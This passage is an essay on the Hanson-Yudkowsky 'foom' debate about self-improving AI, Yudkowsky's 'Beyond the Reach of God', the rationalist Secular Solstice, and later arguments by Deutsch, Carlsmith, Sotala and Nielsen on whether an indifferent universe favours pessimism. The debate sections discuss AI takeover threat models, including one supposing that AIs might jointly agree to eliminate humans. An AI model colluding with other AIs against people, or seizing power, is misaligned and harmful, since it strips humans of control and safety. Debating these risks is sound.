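The debate began on 12 November 2008, less than six weeks after the essay. It was about what both men called "foom", the idea that an AI able to improve itself could very quickly go from unremarkable to powerful enough to take over the world. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the gains to itself until it can dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

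The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext, the linked text that the web later used. The team was far ahead on the most powerful invention of the century, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small improvements from a large community, and that a few great insights don't put one team far ahead of everybody else. Yudkowsky found the comparison between a mouse and a self-improving AI "flabbergasting", because Engelbart's tools helped people work but didn't change the human brain.

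That difference was central to Yudkowsky's case. Natural selection built brains, and brains built science, but science has not yet redesigned the brain. He compared this to a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow at constant speed. If the wheelbarrow moved faster the further it had gone, its progress would be exponential. He argued that an AI that rewrites the part of itself that does the rewriting would be like the accelerating wheelbarrow, and would either stall because it was too weak to improve itself or improve very rapidly.

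Hanson replied that a feedback loop is not enough to cause a foom. Economies are full of loops in which one improvement speeds up another, and the usual result is steady growth, because other things get harder. Suppose an AI's ability doubles. If it then improves 1.5 times as fast as before, the next doubling will take a third longer, and growth will gradually slow down. If it improves three times as fast, the next doubling will take a third less time, and growth will explode. Whether a foom happens depends on which case is closer to the truth.

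Yudkowsky offered two reasons to expect the faster case. The first was that evolution had applied roughly constant pressure to humans' ancestors and did not seem to need exponentially more time for each further step in intelligence. The second was that human thinking has obvious flaws. He reckoned that scientists would do their mental work at least a thousand times faster if they never chased red herrings, clung to silly ideas or stopped to go to the bathroom. Hanson answered that he could see that a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car. This is a fair reply, since knowing that an improvement exists is different from knowing how to find it. Yudkowsky partly accepted that the matter was unsettled. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) presents the returns a mind gets from using its intelligence to improve itself as a set of open questions.

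Hanson's main objection was about locality, or whether one project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. He distinguished an AI's architecture, its few most basic design features, from its content, the many separate things it knows. If AIs improve mostly by adding content, and companies buy and share content, the whole industry may grow very fast without any single firm getting far ahead. To do so, a project would need a rapid series of deep insights about architecture. Even twenty insights that each doubled its power would make it only about a million times stronger, and Hanson thought a takeover would need vastly more. On 10 December he put the required growth at some sixty doublings in a week, or one every three hours. Yudkowsky said this misdescribed his view. He imagined some years of work before the critical point, and he held that a two-year takeoff would support his argument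 as well as a one-week takeoff.

*Foom Debate, Again*, a later post by Hanson, makes the historical case more carefully. In the last few million years, dozens of factors affecting growth have come and gone, but overall growth has made a sudden and lasting jump only three times: with the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry. Each time, the gains spread more equally than before. An AI's ability to redesign its own mind would be one more new factor, and most have not caused a jump. Yudkowsky called this kind of argument "reference class tennis", because each side can choose a group of past events that favours its own conclusion. He preferred to compare AI with the origin of natural selection and the arrival of human minds. Both samples are small, with three events for Hanson and two for Yudkowsky, and Hanson himself called his evidence "useful if weak". He also wrote that ideas from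 economics should guide thinking about AI until people see substantial self-improvement in AI, which means that direct observation should then count for more than either man's historical comparison.

Hanson's argument about locality is a better reason not to fear a single runaway AI than not to fear AIs in general. Yudkowsky argued that even if no AI pulls far ahead of the others, all of them together might pull far ahead of humans, and could then agree to cut out the slow and defenceless species that contributes nothing. Hanson answered that AIs would need property rights and courts to keep the peace among themselves, and that it would be hard to exterminate one group of owners without endangering the institutions that protect the rest. The historical evidence for this is mixed. European settlers in North America kept strict property laws among themselves while they took land from the people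 who already lived there. Hanson's answer needs some way to distinguish that case from the case of AIs. He could reply that settlers and natives never shared one legal system, whereas AIs would begin inside the human one.

None of this makes Hanson an optimist by default, because his objections all concern q, the chance that an AI with bad goals would overpower everyone. To use invented figures, suppose he and Yudkowsky both gave an even chance that a powerful AI would have bad goals. If one of them thought such an AI had a 40 per cent chance of overpowering everyone, he should put the danger at 20 per cent, and if the other thought it had a 2 per cent chance, he should put it at 1 per cent. By the end they nearly agreed on what to do. Hanson said that somebody should be working on Yudkowsky's plans even if the chance of needing them was rather small, and that he objected only when so many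 people overestimated that chance that other problems were neglected.

### Guardrails and padding

In the essay, Yudkowsky proposes building the protection that the universe does not supply. People can't change the laws of physics, he writes, but they could "build some guardrails and put down some padding" in the part of the universe that their actions can still reach. A seat belt, for example, relies on the same neutral physics as the crash, and it works because somebody designed it to protect the passenger. Under the essay, Yudkowsky added that he really did intend to fix the universe, or at least his local region of it.

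One commenter thought this hopeless, and wrote that trying to make reality "a safe and cozy haven" would only cause harm. Another replied that they had once nursed an abandoned kitten back to health and found it a home, and asked whether they had harmed it. This is a good counterexample to the claim that such efforts only cause harm, but it doesn't show that larger efforts are safe.

Safeguards lower q but do not restore g. A safeguard can be badly made or wear out, and someone who treats it as a guarantee has returned to the attitude that Yudkowsky was trying to give up. But an imperfect safeguard can still be very valuable. Cutting a steady risk from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent a year raises the chance of lasting 1,000 years from 37 to 90 per cent. If people keep cutting the risk fast enough for the yearly risks to have a finite sum, humanity has some chance of lasting indefinitely.

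The strongest protection Yudkowsky envisioned was a friendly superintelligence, which could handle problems where a single failure means death. In the debate he said he would choose one that set up a world with better rules and then faded into the background, "silent as the laws of Nature once were". But people would have to build it without its help, so they would first have to face the danger it was meant to remove. On 15 December 2008 he told Hanson that the person most likely to destroy the world in his story was the one trying to save it, and that its drama was that of "facing an adult problem in a neutral universe" rather than a battle between good and evil.

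Hanson also thought that most people who believed such a project could succeed would regard it as an act of war, however kind its builders said the AI would be. He proposed insurance, testing, shared information and having developers own stakes in one another's firms, so that nobody gains too much by finishing first. These safeguards don't require any single project to get everything right, but they depend on the transition being slow enough for insurers and courts to keep up. For people who doubt that it will be, *If Anyone Builds It* proposes stopping the development of more powerful AI until there has been much more time to learn how to do it safely.

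## Too dark in tone? Readers' reactions and the winter readings since 2011

Yudkowsky expected people to find *Beyond the Reach of God* gloomy. He opens by suggesting that readers who want to keep their biases because biases make them happy should consider stopping there, unless they have something to protect, such as their own life. Near the end, he advises anyone who values happiness above everything else to think about their lack of protection just long enough to get health insurance, wear a seat belt and perhaps sign up for cryonics (freezing the body after death in the hope of later revival). "Not every child needs to stare Nature in the eyes," he writes. He asks people to confront that lack of protection fully only if they plan to take on a problem where one failure means death.

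Dread has no value of its own in the essay, since someone who buckles a seat belt without any dark thoughts is just as safe in a crash. But Yudkowsky is less fair to his critics. He predicts that a commenter will scold him for his tone and list reasons why a neutral universe is lovely, and he treats this as another case of the belief he is attacking, that life may be dark only up to a point. Some complaints about tone may well come from that belief, but readers can dislike the tone and still accept the argument, just as a doctor can think a colleague broke bad news too harshly without doubting the diagnosis. Whether the essay is too dark depends largely on how it affects its readers.

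Yudkowsky adds "a few hopeful words" because he doesn't want to cause needless despair. Besides the guardrails and padding, he imagines a world where children still burn their fingers but are never run over by a car, and where the raw universe is just another problem for a superintelligence to solve. He hedges these hopes with "if", "might" and "maybe", then points out that building such a mind is a problem for adults, and humanity has not yet grown up. He ends the essay by asking how a child can solve an adult problem.

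### What readers felt

Few of the commenters sounded frightened. The reader who realized they had never really felt the future was at risk wrote that the world now felt like "a bit scarier of a place", but expected day-to-day life to distract them again soon. One person already lived with this awareness. Another felt no sadness because they took the facts neutrally, and a third had gone through their depression earlier, when they finally understood evolution. Someone else often felt an impulse to disbelieve that an existential risk was really possible, and had to consciously suppress it.

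One commenter thought the essay went from "the universe is allowed to be horrible" to "let's despair", when the next step should be to ask how to make things better. The commenter wrote that babies cry because crying brings an adult, but that here we are the only adults. When someone objected that all feelings are pointless in that sense, another reader answered that despair does have an effect, because it stops people from acting. Yudkowsky would presumably agree, since he never recommends despair.

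Yudkowsky had less to offer readers who asked what they should do. One commenter imagined people finishing the essay, resolving that humanity must save itself, and going back the next morning to their boring corporate programming jobs. The commenter hoped they could do more than send money to Yudkowsky's institute. Yudkowsky replied that nonprofits doing skilled work find it extraordinarily difficult to use volunteers. That may have been true, but alarmed readers with nothing to do seem more likely to despair.

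### Whether Friendly AI replaces God

A commenter called Caledonian wrote that Friendly AI was just Yudkowsky's reaction to leaving Judaism, and that there would be no "magical sky daddy" whatever anybody did. One reader who replied accepted the comparison but saw nothing wrong with it, and thought "God doesn't exist, let's build one" was a more productive attitude than "God doesn't exist, how terrible".

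Caledonian's charge has some support in the essay. Yudkowsky remembers having a higher authority to take care of whatever he couldn't handle himself, and the future he hopes for sounds a lot like good parenting. But Friendly AI would do only some of what God did, and unlike the God he remembers, it did not already exist and could fail. He thought the attempt to build it might kill everyone. Yudkowsky later objected to Horgan that psychoanalysing people doesn't settle facts, and that objection applies to Caledonian's charge too.

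Yudkowsky also wrote in the comments that he wanted to build a "Very Powerful Optimization Process", not a parent. He hoped it would have no experiences and no worth of its own, and that it would protect people as they grew up but not take their place. A commenter answered that it would take their place anyway, because cancer researchers, relief workers and everyone else trying to act like an adult would no longer be needed. This objection is stronger than Caledonian's because it concerns what the machine would do to people rather than why Yudkowsky wants it.

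Other commenters were more worried about Yudkowsky's admirers. One thought their devotion reeked of "cultism and dogma", and another warned that messianic airs would put off the trained scientists he needed. Yudkowsky asked for a little poetic licence, and remarked that the essayist Paul Graham also had people following him around calling him a cult leader. Seventeen years later, The New York Times' *The Rise of Silicon Valley’s Techno-Religion* (2025) made a similar comparison, describing Lighthaven, an old hotel in Berkeley where the rationalists (the community that formed around Yudkowsky's writings) gather, as a temple to the pursuit of AI and the future of humanity. By then the rationalists also held a midwinter ceremony, with his essay among the readings.

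### A reading in the dark

Raymond Arnold, a web developer who had left Catholicism, tried out the ceremony, called the Secular Solstice, on 19 friends in a New York apartment in December 2011, according to Religion News Service's *At Bay Area’s Secular Solstice, Rationalists grapple with AI doomsday* (2025). Arnold, who posts on LessWrong as Raemon, wrote afterwards that solstice celebrations had not been truly scary for a long time and that this was a mistake. In early farming societies, people who had not prepared for winter starved, as did some who had.

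The evening began with many lamps and comic songs. The lights went out one by one as the songs grew darker, and the evening ended with singing about a better tomorrow. The group also repeated the Litany of Tarski, a formula in which the speaker asks to believe something if it is true and to disbelieve it if false. The formula works equally well for good and bad possibilities, but the group applied it to a darker possibility each time, whereas someone practising calibration would also apply it to pleasant surprises.

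For this event Arnold prepared *Beyond the Reach of God, Abridged for Spoken Word* (2011), which cut the essay from 3,315 words to 1,090. He called it a collection of "some of the most depressing sentences I've ever read". He kept Genghis Khan, the doomed peasant, the advice to people who would rather be happy, and the hopeful words, which make up about a tenth of the reading. He left out Hitler and Shirer, Yudkowsky's admission that he invented the thought experiment to break his own optimism, and Yudkowsky's remark that people who cannot picture the worst are not ready to argue about probabilities.

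The text had to be cut for a reading of six or seven minutes. The reading still includes Yudkowsky's confession that he once believed human extinction was not allowed, but it omits that he devised the exercise to correct himself and gives no hint that the likelihood of extinction is still an open question. Arnold's first listeners were friends who had read the original posts and could fill in the gaps, but a larger audience is less likely to be able to.

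If anything, Arnold's readers wanted the text darker. One missed a paragraph in which the Khan tortures people to death, and Arnold restored a shortened version. Another had already written a private version that expanded the horrors and trimmed the parts about rationality. That reader thought it was twice as dark as the original and more emotionally powerful. People who enjoy a bleak text for its emotional force may keep making it bleaker regardless of how dangerous the world is.

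At the 2012 New York solstice, the essay came after the cheerful songs and before the darkest part of the evening, and was followed by songs about being alone and unprotected. Another of Yudkowsky's pieces came next, while one candle still burned. It was about how natural selection, an unfeeling process, produced creatures that love. Someone put out the candle, and after a silence Arnold talked about his grandmother's slow decline and death. He ended by talking about the chemotherapy that had given her extra years and the people in the room who were working on medicine, poverty and humanity's survival.

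The order of the speeches matters because the reading offers little comfort. Arnold (2017), in *Fixing Moment of Darkness*, wrote that the essay "mostly works fine" as the speech that makes everyone sad, but that the next speech has to take people slightly deeper and then lead them back into the light. He found this second speech much harder to supply because the best ones were intensely personal. Another organiser, Daniel Speyer, suggested an oath instead. After hearing that nobody out there will help them, the audience would hear scores of people promise to help.

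### From "might not" to "probably won't"

In *Deep atheism and AI risk* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith remembers his first solstice, shortly after Donald Trump's election in 2016. The speakers' message was "it might not be OK; we don't know." Carlsmith was grateful to be spared the hollow feeling of hearing comforting words from someone who has no evidence for them. But he also questions the rationalist saying that people can stand the truth because they are already enduring it. He points out that enduring a fact is different from enduring the knowledge of it, and that such knowledge has broken some people. This supports Yudkowsky's advice that some readers should stop reading.

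In December 2025, Arnold sat on the edge of a dark stage in Berkeley and told an audience of nearly 500, his voice breaking, "I don't think we're gonna make it." He was making a forecast about AI. The speakers Carlsmith heard had claimed only that nobody could promise a good outcome, and Yudkowsky's essay claims no more than that.

He had thought about the danger of doing this. He writes in *Follow-through on Bay Solstice* (2025) that he wanted people to grieve in advance so that a vague fear would have less power over them, and that he was not asking anyone to adopt his view. He thinks organisers should not use a ceremony with a "somewhat-hypnotic arc" to shape beliefs. He held three rehearsals, invited people he expected to dislike the theme, and rewrote speeches in response. Still, speaking close to tears in a dark theatre can persuade an audience even when the speaker doesn't intend it.

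The rest of the evening was meant to raise people's spirits. Religion News Service reports that the lights came up during songs called "Not Resigned" and "Brighter than Today". The AI safety researcher Robert Miles adapted C. S. Lewis's 1948 essay about nuclear war, hoping that AI, when it comes, would find people teaching, singing and playing with children. Yudkowsky stood up and said, "Going insane because the world is ending is a skill issue." In the last song, people waved goodbye to a dying Sun as they left for other stars.

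According to Arnold, a small minority of those who gave feedback felt alienated or annoyed, while plenty of others found the evening moving or even healing. Some people had left halfway through, before the part meant to help them. An attendee who stayed to the end commented on *Follow-through on Bay Solstice* that the middle hour had brought back grief and anger, and that the hopeful section felt weakly argued after it. This person had left the 2024 solstice defiant and ready to do their part, but left this one angry and sad, and called it "Depression as a service". They were still glad that somebody had tried it.

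Not every solstice is like this. *Seattle Secular Solstice 2025* (datawitch, 2025) announced an evening on the theme of progress, and *Retrospective on Copenhagen Secular Solstice 2025* describes twelve people around a table in the host's living room. Even in Berkeley, the 2024 event was mostly about the daily lives of people who don't expect to change the world.

### Calibrated or merely gloomier?

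A song contains no information about AI. Suppose someone arrives at a solstice gathering thinking the risk of extinction is 20 per cent, hears no new argument, and leaves thinking it is 40 per cent. Either the mood raised their estimate, or their first estimate was too low because they had been unwilling to look at the danger. The evening made their estimate more accurate only in the second case, and the two cases probably feel much the same to them.

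Nobody appears to have compared people who attended the winter readings with people who wanted tickets and couldn't get them, scoring both groups on forecasts about events over the following year. The available evidence is testimony, mostly from people who chose to attend and write about it.

Some evidence suggests that the ceremony does not make everyone a pessimist. Arnold guessed that fewer than a quarter of the people at the 2025 event shared his pessimism, after more than a decade of such evenings. Anna Tchetchetkine, who directed the 2023 event and sings in the choir, told Religion News Service that she is "not as doomy" as he is. In *Little Echo*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) agrees with Arnold that the odds are against humanity, but during the evening an old advertising slogan for the US football team came into his head, "I believe that we will win". This is close to the feeling that misled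 Yudkowsky in his youth, but Mowshowitz recognises it as a feeling and plans according to the odds.

The Covid pandemic is the nearest thing to a test, because people now know how it went. Arnold thinks the rationalists were right to take the virus seriously early, but that a year later many of them were stuck in habits that were probably too cautious. A well-calibrated group should relax at good news as readily as it becomes alarmed at bad news. His account suggests that the rationalists were better at responding to bad news, though it doesn't show that dark readings were the reason.

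The solstice may not be mainly about calibration. Jeffrey Heninger, a Christian who works at an AI safety office, attended the 2023 event and wrote in *General Thoughts on Secular Solstice* (2024) that he disagreed with its overall story. A reader replied that preaching humility and acceptance instead of striving would go against one of the ceremony's core purposes. If the purpose is to make people try harder, an evening that leaves them angry and sad has failed them, even if its forecast was accurate.

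One person who stayed away in 2025 also worried that people in this community gain status by being sad in public, and that speakers compete to make the audience cry. Arnold takes the concern seriously, although he thinks the group's average pessimism is about right as a prediction. He believes that confronting extinction directly was worth doing once, but that doing it every year would be "a bad mistake".

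## 2011 to 2026: does an indifferent universe favour pessimism?

If physical laws operate without regard to human welfare, they won't stop people from either destroying themselves or curing every disease. In Conway's Game of Life, the same rules produce an empty grid from one starting pattern and a permanent beehive from another. Concluding that the future will probably be bad requires a premise that Yudkowsky's argument in *Beyond the Reach of God* doesn't contain.

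The earlier model of guarantees needs one more term to show this. Let h be a person's confidence that something guarantees ruin, such as fate or a flaw in human nature that nobody could overcome. As before, g is their confidence that something guarantees survival, and q is the risk if neither is guaranteed. The total risk is then h + (1 − g − h) × q. With q at 10 per cent, a believer who is 90 per cent sure of protection should put the total at 1 per cent, and a fatalist who is 90 per cent sure of doom should put it at 91 per cent. If both accept that neither outcome is guaranteed, g and h fall to zero and both should put the risk at 10 per cent, which is higher than the believer's first estimate and much lower than the fatalist's.

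Yudkowsky wrote for believers because he had been one. For people already inclined to gloom, the same premise can turn into a rule that nobody should ever feel safe. Kaj Sotala, who had met this idea among rationalists, argues against it in *Most people should probably feel safe most of the time*. Its defenders argue that feeling safe means believing nothing bad will happen, that something bad can always happen, and that feeling safe is therefore an error. Sotala responds that the same reasoning would make feeling unsafe an error too, since it means believing things won't go well, when they always can. Both arguments fail because they treat what is possible as if it were likely.

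Pessimists can accept that an indifferent universe permits good and bad futures equally and still argue that good ones are much less likely, just as a lottery's rules allow any ticket to win but almost all tickets lose.

### Deutsch's optimism

The physicist David Deutsch starts from the same premise as Yudkowsky but calls his conclusion optimism. Deutsch (2007), in *What Are You Optimistic About?*, wrote that there is "no anthropocentric spite built into the laws of physics" to halt human improvement at some fixed point. He also rejected the idea that nature punishes pride by making every success bring some hidden harm. His claim that there is no such limit on improvement is compatible with Yudkowsky's claim that there is no limit to how bad things can get.

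Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) turns this into the principle that all evils come from insufficient knowledge. He argues for it by considering any physical change people might want, such as reversing ageing. Either a law of nature forbids the change, or people could bring it about if they knew how. He sees no third possibility. If the change stayed out of reach whatever anyone knew, that would be a regular feature of the world, and the law of nature that explained it would forbid the change.

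In *The Principle of Optimism*, an extract from the book, Deutsch presents optimism as first of all a way of explaining failure, rather than a forecast. On this view, when people try to improve something and fail, it is because they "did not know enough, in time", not because a god or law thwarted them. The physicist Michael Berry (2011), in his review *The Beginning of Infinity*, likewise found that Deutsch's optimism rests on confidence in human inventiveness and not on a belief that all is for the best.

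Deutsch includes the words "in time", but his principle doesn't help predict whether the knowledge will arrive before the disaster. The Black Death reached Europe in 1347 and killed perhaps a third or more of its people. Streptomycin, a drug that cures plague, comes from a soil microbe, so the source of a cure was already in the ground, but nobody found it until 1943. Deutsch can correctly say that the victims died of ignorance, but Yudkowsky is also right if he says they faced a problem they had no chance of solving.

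A simple model shows how much the timing matters. Suppose a disaster and the discovery that would prevent it each have a fixed chance of coming in any given year. If the discovery takes 20 years on average and the disaster takes 10, the discovery comes first one time in three (10 / (10 + 20)). If the averages are swapped, it comes first two times in three, though Deutsch's principle is true in both cases.

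Finding knowledge can also be much harder than using it. Anyone who knows a lock's 100-digit code can open it, and no law of nature forbids knowing the code. But finding it by trial and error, at a billion tries a second, would take far longer than the age of the universe. Some of the problems people care about may be like that. Others turn out to have a shortcut, and people usually can't tell which kind a problem is until somebody solves it.

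Killing everyone is also a physical change, so by Deutsch's own reasoning people with the right knowledge could do it if no law of physics forbids it. His reply is that the wish to do it comes from ignorance. In Horgan's interview with him, *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, he said that war is an evil, that all evils are due to lack of knowledge, and that world peace is possible. But physicists built the atomic bomb in 1945 and nobody has yet discovered how to end war, so people can learn how to make a weapon before they learn how to live safely with it.

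Deutsch's optimism affects what people try. He told Horgan that the best response to climate change is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, followed by coping with the effects and then by cutting emissions. He complained that people were delaying geoengineering for fear that it would distract from cutting emissions. Whether or not his ranking is right, someone who believes a solution exists has more reason to look for one and to object to delays, and is not relying on default optimism.

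### What Carlsmith means by deep atheism

Carlsmith's essay *Deep atheism and AI risk*, posted in January 2024, is the fullest attempt to explain what pessimists believe beyond the claim that the universe is indifferent. It draws on the story of Timothy Treadwell, who lived among grizzly bears for several years and professed his love for them before one killed and ate him. The film-maker Werner Herzog thought Treadwell had failed to take seriously the "overwhelming indifference of Nature". Carlsmith finds a similar mistrust of Nature in Yudkowsky's writings and calls it deep atheism.

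In Carlsmith's terms, a shallow atheist has only stopped believing in a perfect God, while a deep atheist also stops trusting whatever might take God's place. For Yudkowsky, this includes nature, parents, teachers, scientific tradition and the rationalists themselves. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's warning "You are not safe. Ever", and a short verse in which the rescuer has no rescuer and there is "only nothingness above".

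Carlsmith separates two ideas that are combined in this outlook. The first is that reality could be terrible, and that nobody may rule out a possibility because it would be too horrible or because they have faith that it is false. He thinks that anyone who wants true beliefs has to accept this. The second is a set of factual claims about how much trust particular things deserve, such as a parent, a government or a natural process. An honest inquirer can conclude from the evidence that some of them deserve a great deal. In principle, Carlsmith writes, such a person could be 99.3 per cent confident that all will be well.

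He complains that Yudkowsky often treats a disagreement about the facts as a failure of honesty. Yudkowsky has written that rejecting his parents' religion broke his trust in the sanity of the people around him, and that nobody starts growing as a rationalist until this trust breaks. But the sanity of other people is a factual question, and a child whose parents reason well would form less accurate beliefs after ceasing to trust them.

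The same mixture appears in LessWrong's explanatory page on the idea, *no safe defense*. It tells readers to apply the full force of their scepticism to everything, and then to trust authorities exactly as far as the evidence warrants. These instructions conflict, because someone with good evidence that a bridge inspector is reliable should cross the bridge without inspecting it themselves.

Carlsmith agrees with much of the factual case. He finds Yudkowsky most powerful on death, above all in what Yudkowsky wrote after his brother Yehuda died at nineteen. Yudkowsky was furious, and imagined burning down God on his throne if God existed. But even in grief he thought the universe was neutral, writing that he had weighed the evidence and did "not believe the universe to be evil".

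Carlsmith is less convinced by Yudkowsky's low opinion of human institutions, such as the US Food and Drug Administration. He suspects that Yudkowsky sometimes measures them against himself. An institution may be inadequate and still do better than the person who wants to overrule it. If a doctor is right 90 per cent of the time and a patient is right 60 per cent of the time, a patient who always overrules the doctor will be wrong more often than one who always defers.

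Very little of this applies to the main argument of the 2008 essay, because Yudkowsky left the probability of disaster open there. But he did make the mistake Carlsmith describes when he suspected that people who thought Hitler was replaceable couldn't accept that so small a cause had done so much harm. The commenter who cited Keynes had a factual reason for disagreeing, which Yudkowsky's explanation did not address.

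### Is good a narrow target?

Carlsmith also reconstructs an argument that would move a person from neutrality to low expectations without evidence about particular cases. It concerns priors, the probabilities a person assigns before looking at such evidence. If a perfect God made everything, then anything real is probably good in some way, even if nobody can see how. Without God, a thing's existence no longer suggests that it is good, so a person needs a separate reason to think so.

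Rationalists call singling out one possibility without a reason "privileging the hypothesis". In a city of a million people, a detective who knows nothing about a murder should give each resident a one in a million chance of being the killer. Singling out one man takes a lot of evidence, so the detective would be wrong to start by discussing him. By analogy, a good outcome is one kind of outcome among many, so people should not expect it before looking at the evidence.

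An indifferent universe is no reason to expect a terrible outcome either, because terrible is also a particular way for things to be. Suppose a world has ten switches, each equally likely to be on or off, and is wonderful if all ten are on and hellish if all ten are off. Each of these outcomes has a 1 in 1,024 chance, and the remaining 1,022 settings are neither. Carlsmith therefore concludes that the default is "blank", although he adds that indifference can easily be bad in its own way. A lifeless planet, for example, is not cruel, but it would disappoint someone who hoped for a flourishing civilisation there.

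Whether an indifferent universe favours pessimism depends on what a person values, so two people who agree completely about physics can still start with opposite expectations. Carlsmith imagines shaking a box of sand, which will almost certainly not produce a sandcastle. That result is bad for someone who wants a sandcastle but good for someone who only wants to avoid one. People who care only about preventing suffering should likewise be optimistic before looking at the world, because most arrangements of matter cannot suffer. Yudkowsky should expect much less, because he thinks a worthwhile future needs many things at once.

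Carlsmith doesn't claim that this argument is rigorous, and he says that priors should give way quickly to evidence. Most arrangements of atoms are not cars, but anyone can walk outside and see a car, because people set out to make them. The argument about sand applies to processes that nobody steers. We can infer little from it about a future that people are trying to shape unless we also know how well they can steer.

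Even where nobody steers towards the good, the evidence can be mixed. Yudkowsky has often mocked biologists who expected animals to evolve restraint in breeding so as not to exhaust their food. He cited an experiment in which the biologist Michael Wade selected beetles for small populations. According to Yudkowsky, the adults adapted by eating eggs and larvae, especially female larvae. Carlsmith checked the paper Yudkowsky cited and found that, on average, adults in the low-population groups ate eggs and larvae less than adults in the comparison groups did, and he found nothing about female larvae.

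A reader on LessWrong then pointed out that the averages hid large differences. Some of the small populations had more cannibalism than the comparison groups, while others took longer to develop or laid fewer eggs. Wade had selected only for small numbers, and the beetles reached them in several ways, some gruesome and some mild. This illustrates neutrality better than the story Yudkowsky told, because selection favoured neither the gruesome ways nor the mild ones.

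### From nature to intelligence

Deep atheism matters for the future once it is extended from nature to AI. Yudkowsky expects a very capable AI to be extremely good at reshaping the world, but he doesn't trust its intelligence to choose what the world should become. On this view, thinking harder can give a mind new facts and expose contradictions among its aims, but it cannot supply an aim from nothing. This is the orthogonality thesis again, and Carlsmith presents it as removing one more thing that might have protected humanity.

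Some philosophers disagree because they think there are moral facts that are not part of nature and hold whatever anyone wants. Carlsmith goes through the possibilities and shows that how reassuring this view is depends on whether and how such facts influence minds. If they have no effect on nature, evolution could not have fitted people's feelings to them, and people have no more reason than a paperclip-making machine to think their own values are the true ones.

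Suppose instead that reasoning well reveals the moral facts and also motivates anyone who sees them to act on them. Intelligent machines and aliens should then come to agree about morality, as they presumably would about arithmetic. The paperclip machine would give up making paperclips once it had thought for long enough, so humanity would have real protection from it. But if reasoning reveals the moral facts without making anyone care, an AI could know what is right and ignore it, much as people accept an argument for giving money away and then keep the money. Carlsmith says that few of these philosophers expect good reasoning alone to make AI safe.

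A reviewer on LessWrong thought this left out a more plausible kind of moral objectivity. The reviewer wrote that real numbers do not exist in some inaccessible place outside nature, and that any advanced reasoner would probably develop something like a number line. Perhaps some moral rules are similar, and different civilisations would arrive at them independently. The reviewer said this would not solve the problem of AI risk, because agreement on a few rules might still leave out most of what humans want, and might come too late to help them.

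Carlsmith also explains why a deep atheist can still find so much to love. Nature produced people without aiming at anything good, and it shaped their feelings in the surroundings where they lived. It is therefore no coincidence that the things people value, such as friendship, food and play, are within their reach. Low expectations of a randomly chosen mind don't carry over to other people. Yudkowsky scorns human stupidity, but he puts his hope in human values and fears that AI will not share them.

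Carlsmith presents this outlook with qualifications. In the essay that closes his series, he separates trusting reality from loving or revering it, so a person who sees no guarantee anywhere need not be cold toward the world. He also cites the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr, who thought that people are creators as well as creatures and have a duty to resist evil. A believer who shares Niebuhr's view need not be complacent, and may work as hard as any atheist to prevent a catastrophe.

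### The price of staying alert

Someone who accepts that every danger is possible still has to decide how much of their limited attention to give each one. Sotala compares this decision to how the US Army sets its units' readiness. At the highest of four main levels, the soldiers are in their vehicles with the weapons manned and the engines running, and can move at once. At the lowest, one soldier in each platoon watches the radio and the turret weapons, and the unit needs up to an hour's notice to move.

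The right level of military readiness depends on how likely an attack is and on the drawbacks of being ready. If the mere possibility of an attack were reason enough, every unit would be kept at the highest level, since an army could need any of them at any moment. Commanders don't order this because it burns fuel, tires the soldiers and stops their other work. Full readiness even involves pulling in the observation posts, leaving nobody there to watch for the enemy.

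The same trade-off applies to a person. Suppose a precaution takes 1 unit of effort and halves the damage from a disaster that would do 1,000 units of harm, measured on the same scale. It prevents 500 units of harm if the disaster happens, so it is worth taking whenever the chance of disaster is above 1 in 500. If the chance is 1 in 100, it prevents 5 units on average, but if the chance is 1 in 10,000, it prevents only a twentieth of a unit and most of the effort is wasted. The size of the loss also matters, so a very small chance of human extinction can justify telescopes that look for asteroids, though not every precaution that anyone might think of.

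Fear is a precaution with especially large drawbacks. Sotala cites work by the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby on a person who is alone at night and thinks that someone is stalking them. The person feels less hungry, plans only for the next few minutes, and needs less evidence to become alarmed, so false alarms become more common. These changes help someone escape an attacker, but they do nothing against an AI that somebody may build in ten years, and they make it harder to think calmly, which might help. Sotala therefore thinks that a person can reasonably feel safe while believing that humanity is in danger.

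He also argues that feeling safe reflects a low probability of immediate danger, rather than an expectation of no harm at all. The probability has to be very low for ordinary life to be tolerable, because a 1 per cent daily chance of attack means a 97 per cent chance of at least one attack within a year. Most people face nothing like that risk, but Sotala says that people in a war zone or an abusive home do, and that they are right to feel unsafe.

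One reader replied to Sotala that people often discover how badly a system works only when they need it, for instance when an insurer refuses to pay or a government mishandles a pandemic. That is a reason to check the insurance policy, and perhaps to trust insurers less, but it does not require constant anxiety. Another reader explained that reassurance often fails because, to a frightened person, it sounds like a strange voice on the radio ordering the troops to stand down, which is what an enemy would say. Such a person may treat good news as a trick, and their fear then no longer responds to evidence.

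Carlsmith uses Sotala's point against Yudkowsky, whose fictional heroes try to keep track of everything themselves. He finds their vigilance "grinding and relentless and tiring" to read about, and suspects that Yudkowsky finds it less draining than most people would. This is a fair criticism of "You are not safe. Ever" as advice for daily life, but it mostly doesn't apply to *Beyond the Reach of God*, where Yudkowsky asks most readers only for easy precautions such as wearing a seat belt.

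### Nielsen's friendly enclaves

The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen compares the universe with worse ones, whereas most people in this debate compare it with an imaginary one that has a protector. In *Notes on deep atheism* (Nielsen, 2025), he agrees that the universe as a whole looks indifferent or even hostile, but he is struck by how much safety people have built inside it. He calls his position optimistic cosmism.

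In our universe, small physical systems such as human beings can do mathematics, find simple theories that explain a great deal, and use them to change their surroundings. We can easily imagine a universe that no creature in it could understand or control. Living things can also copy themselves, repair damage and evolve, and immune systems, courts and armies keep some places fairly safe some of the time. Nielsen points out that several billion people will be well fed for most of their lives, learn to read and live past seventy. He regards this as an achievement that depended on surprising facts about physics as well as on human effort.

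Nielsen notes a reason for caution about this evidence, which is that observers can only find themselves in a universe friendly enough for them to exist. But this explains only that minimum level of friendliness. People were already wondering about the universe two centuries ago, when life expectancy at birth was about thirty years. The improvement since then goes well beyond what observers need to exist, so it is evidence of how far people can improve their own surroundings.

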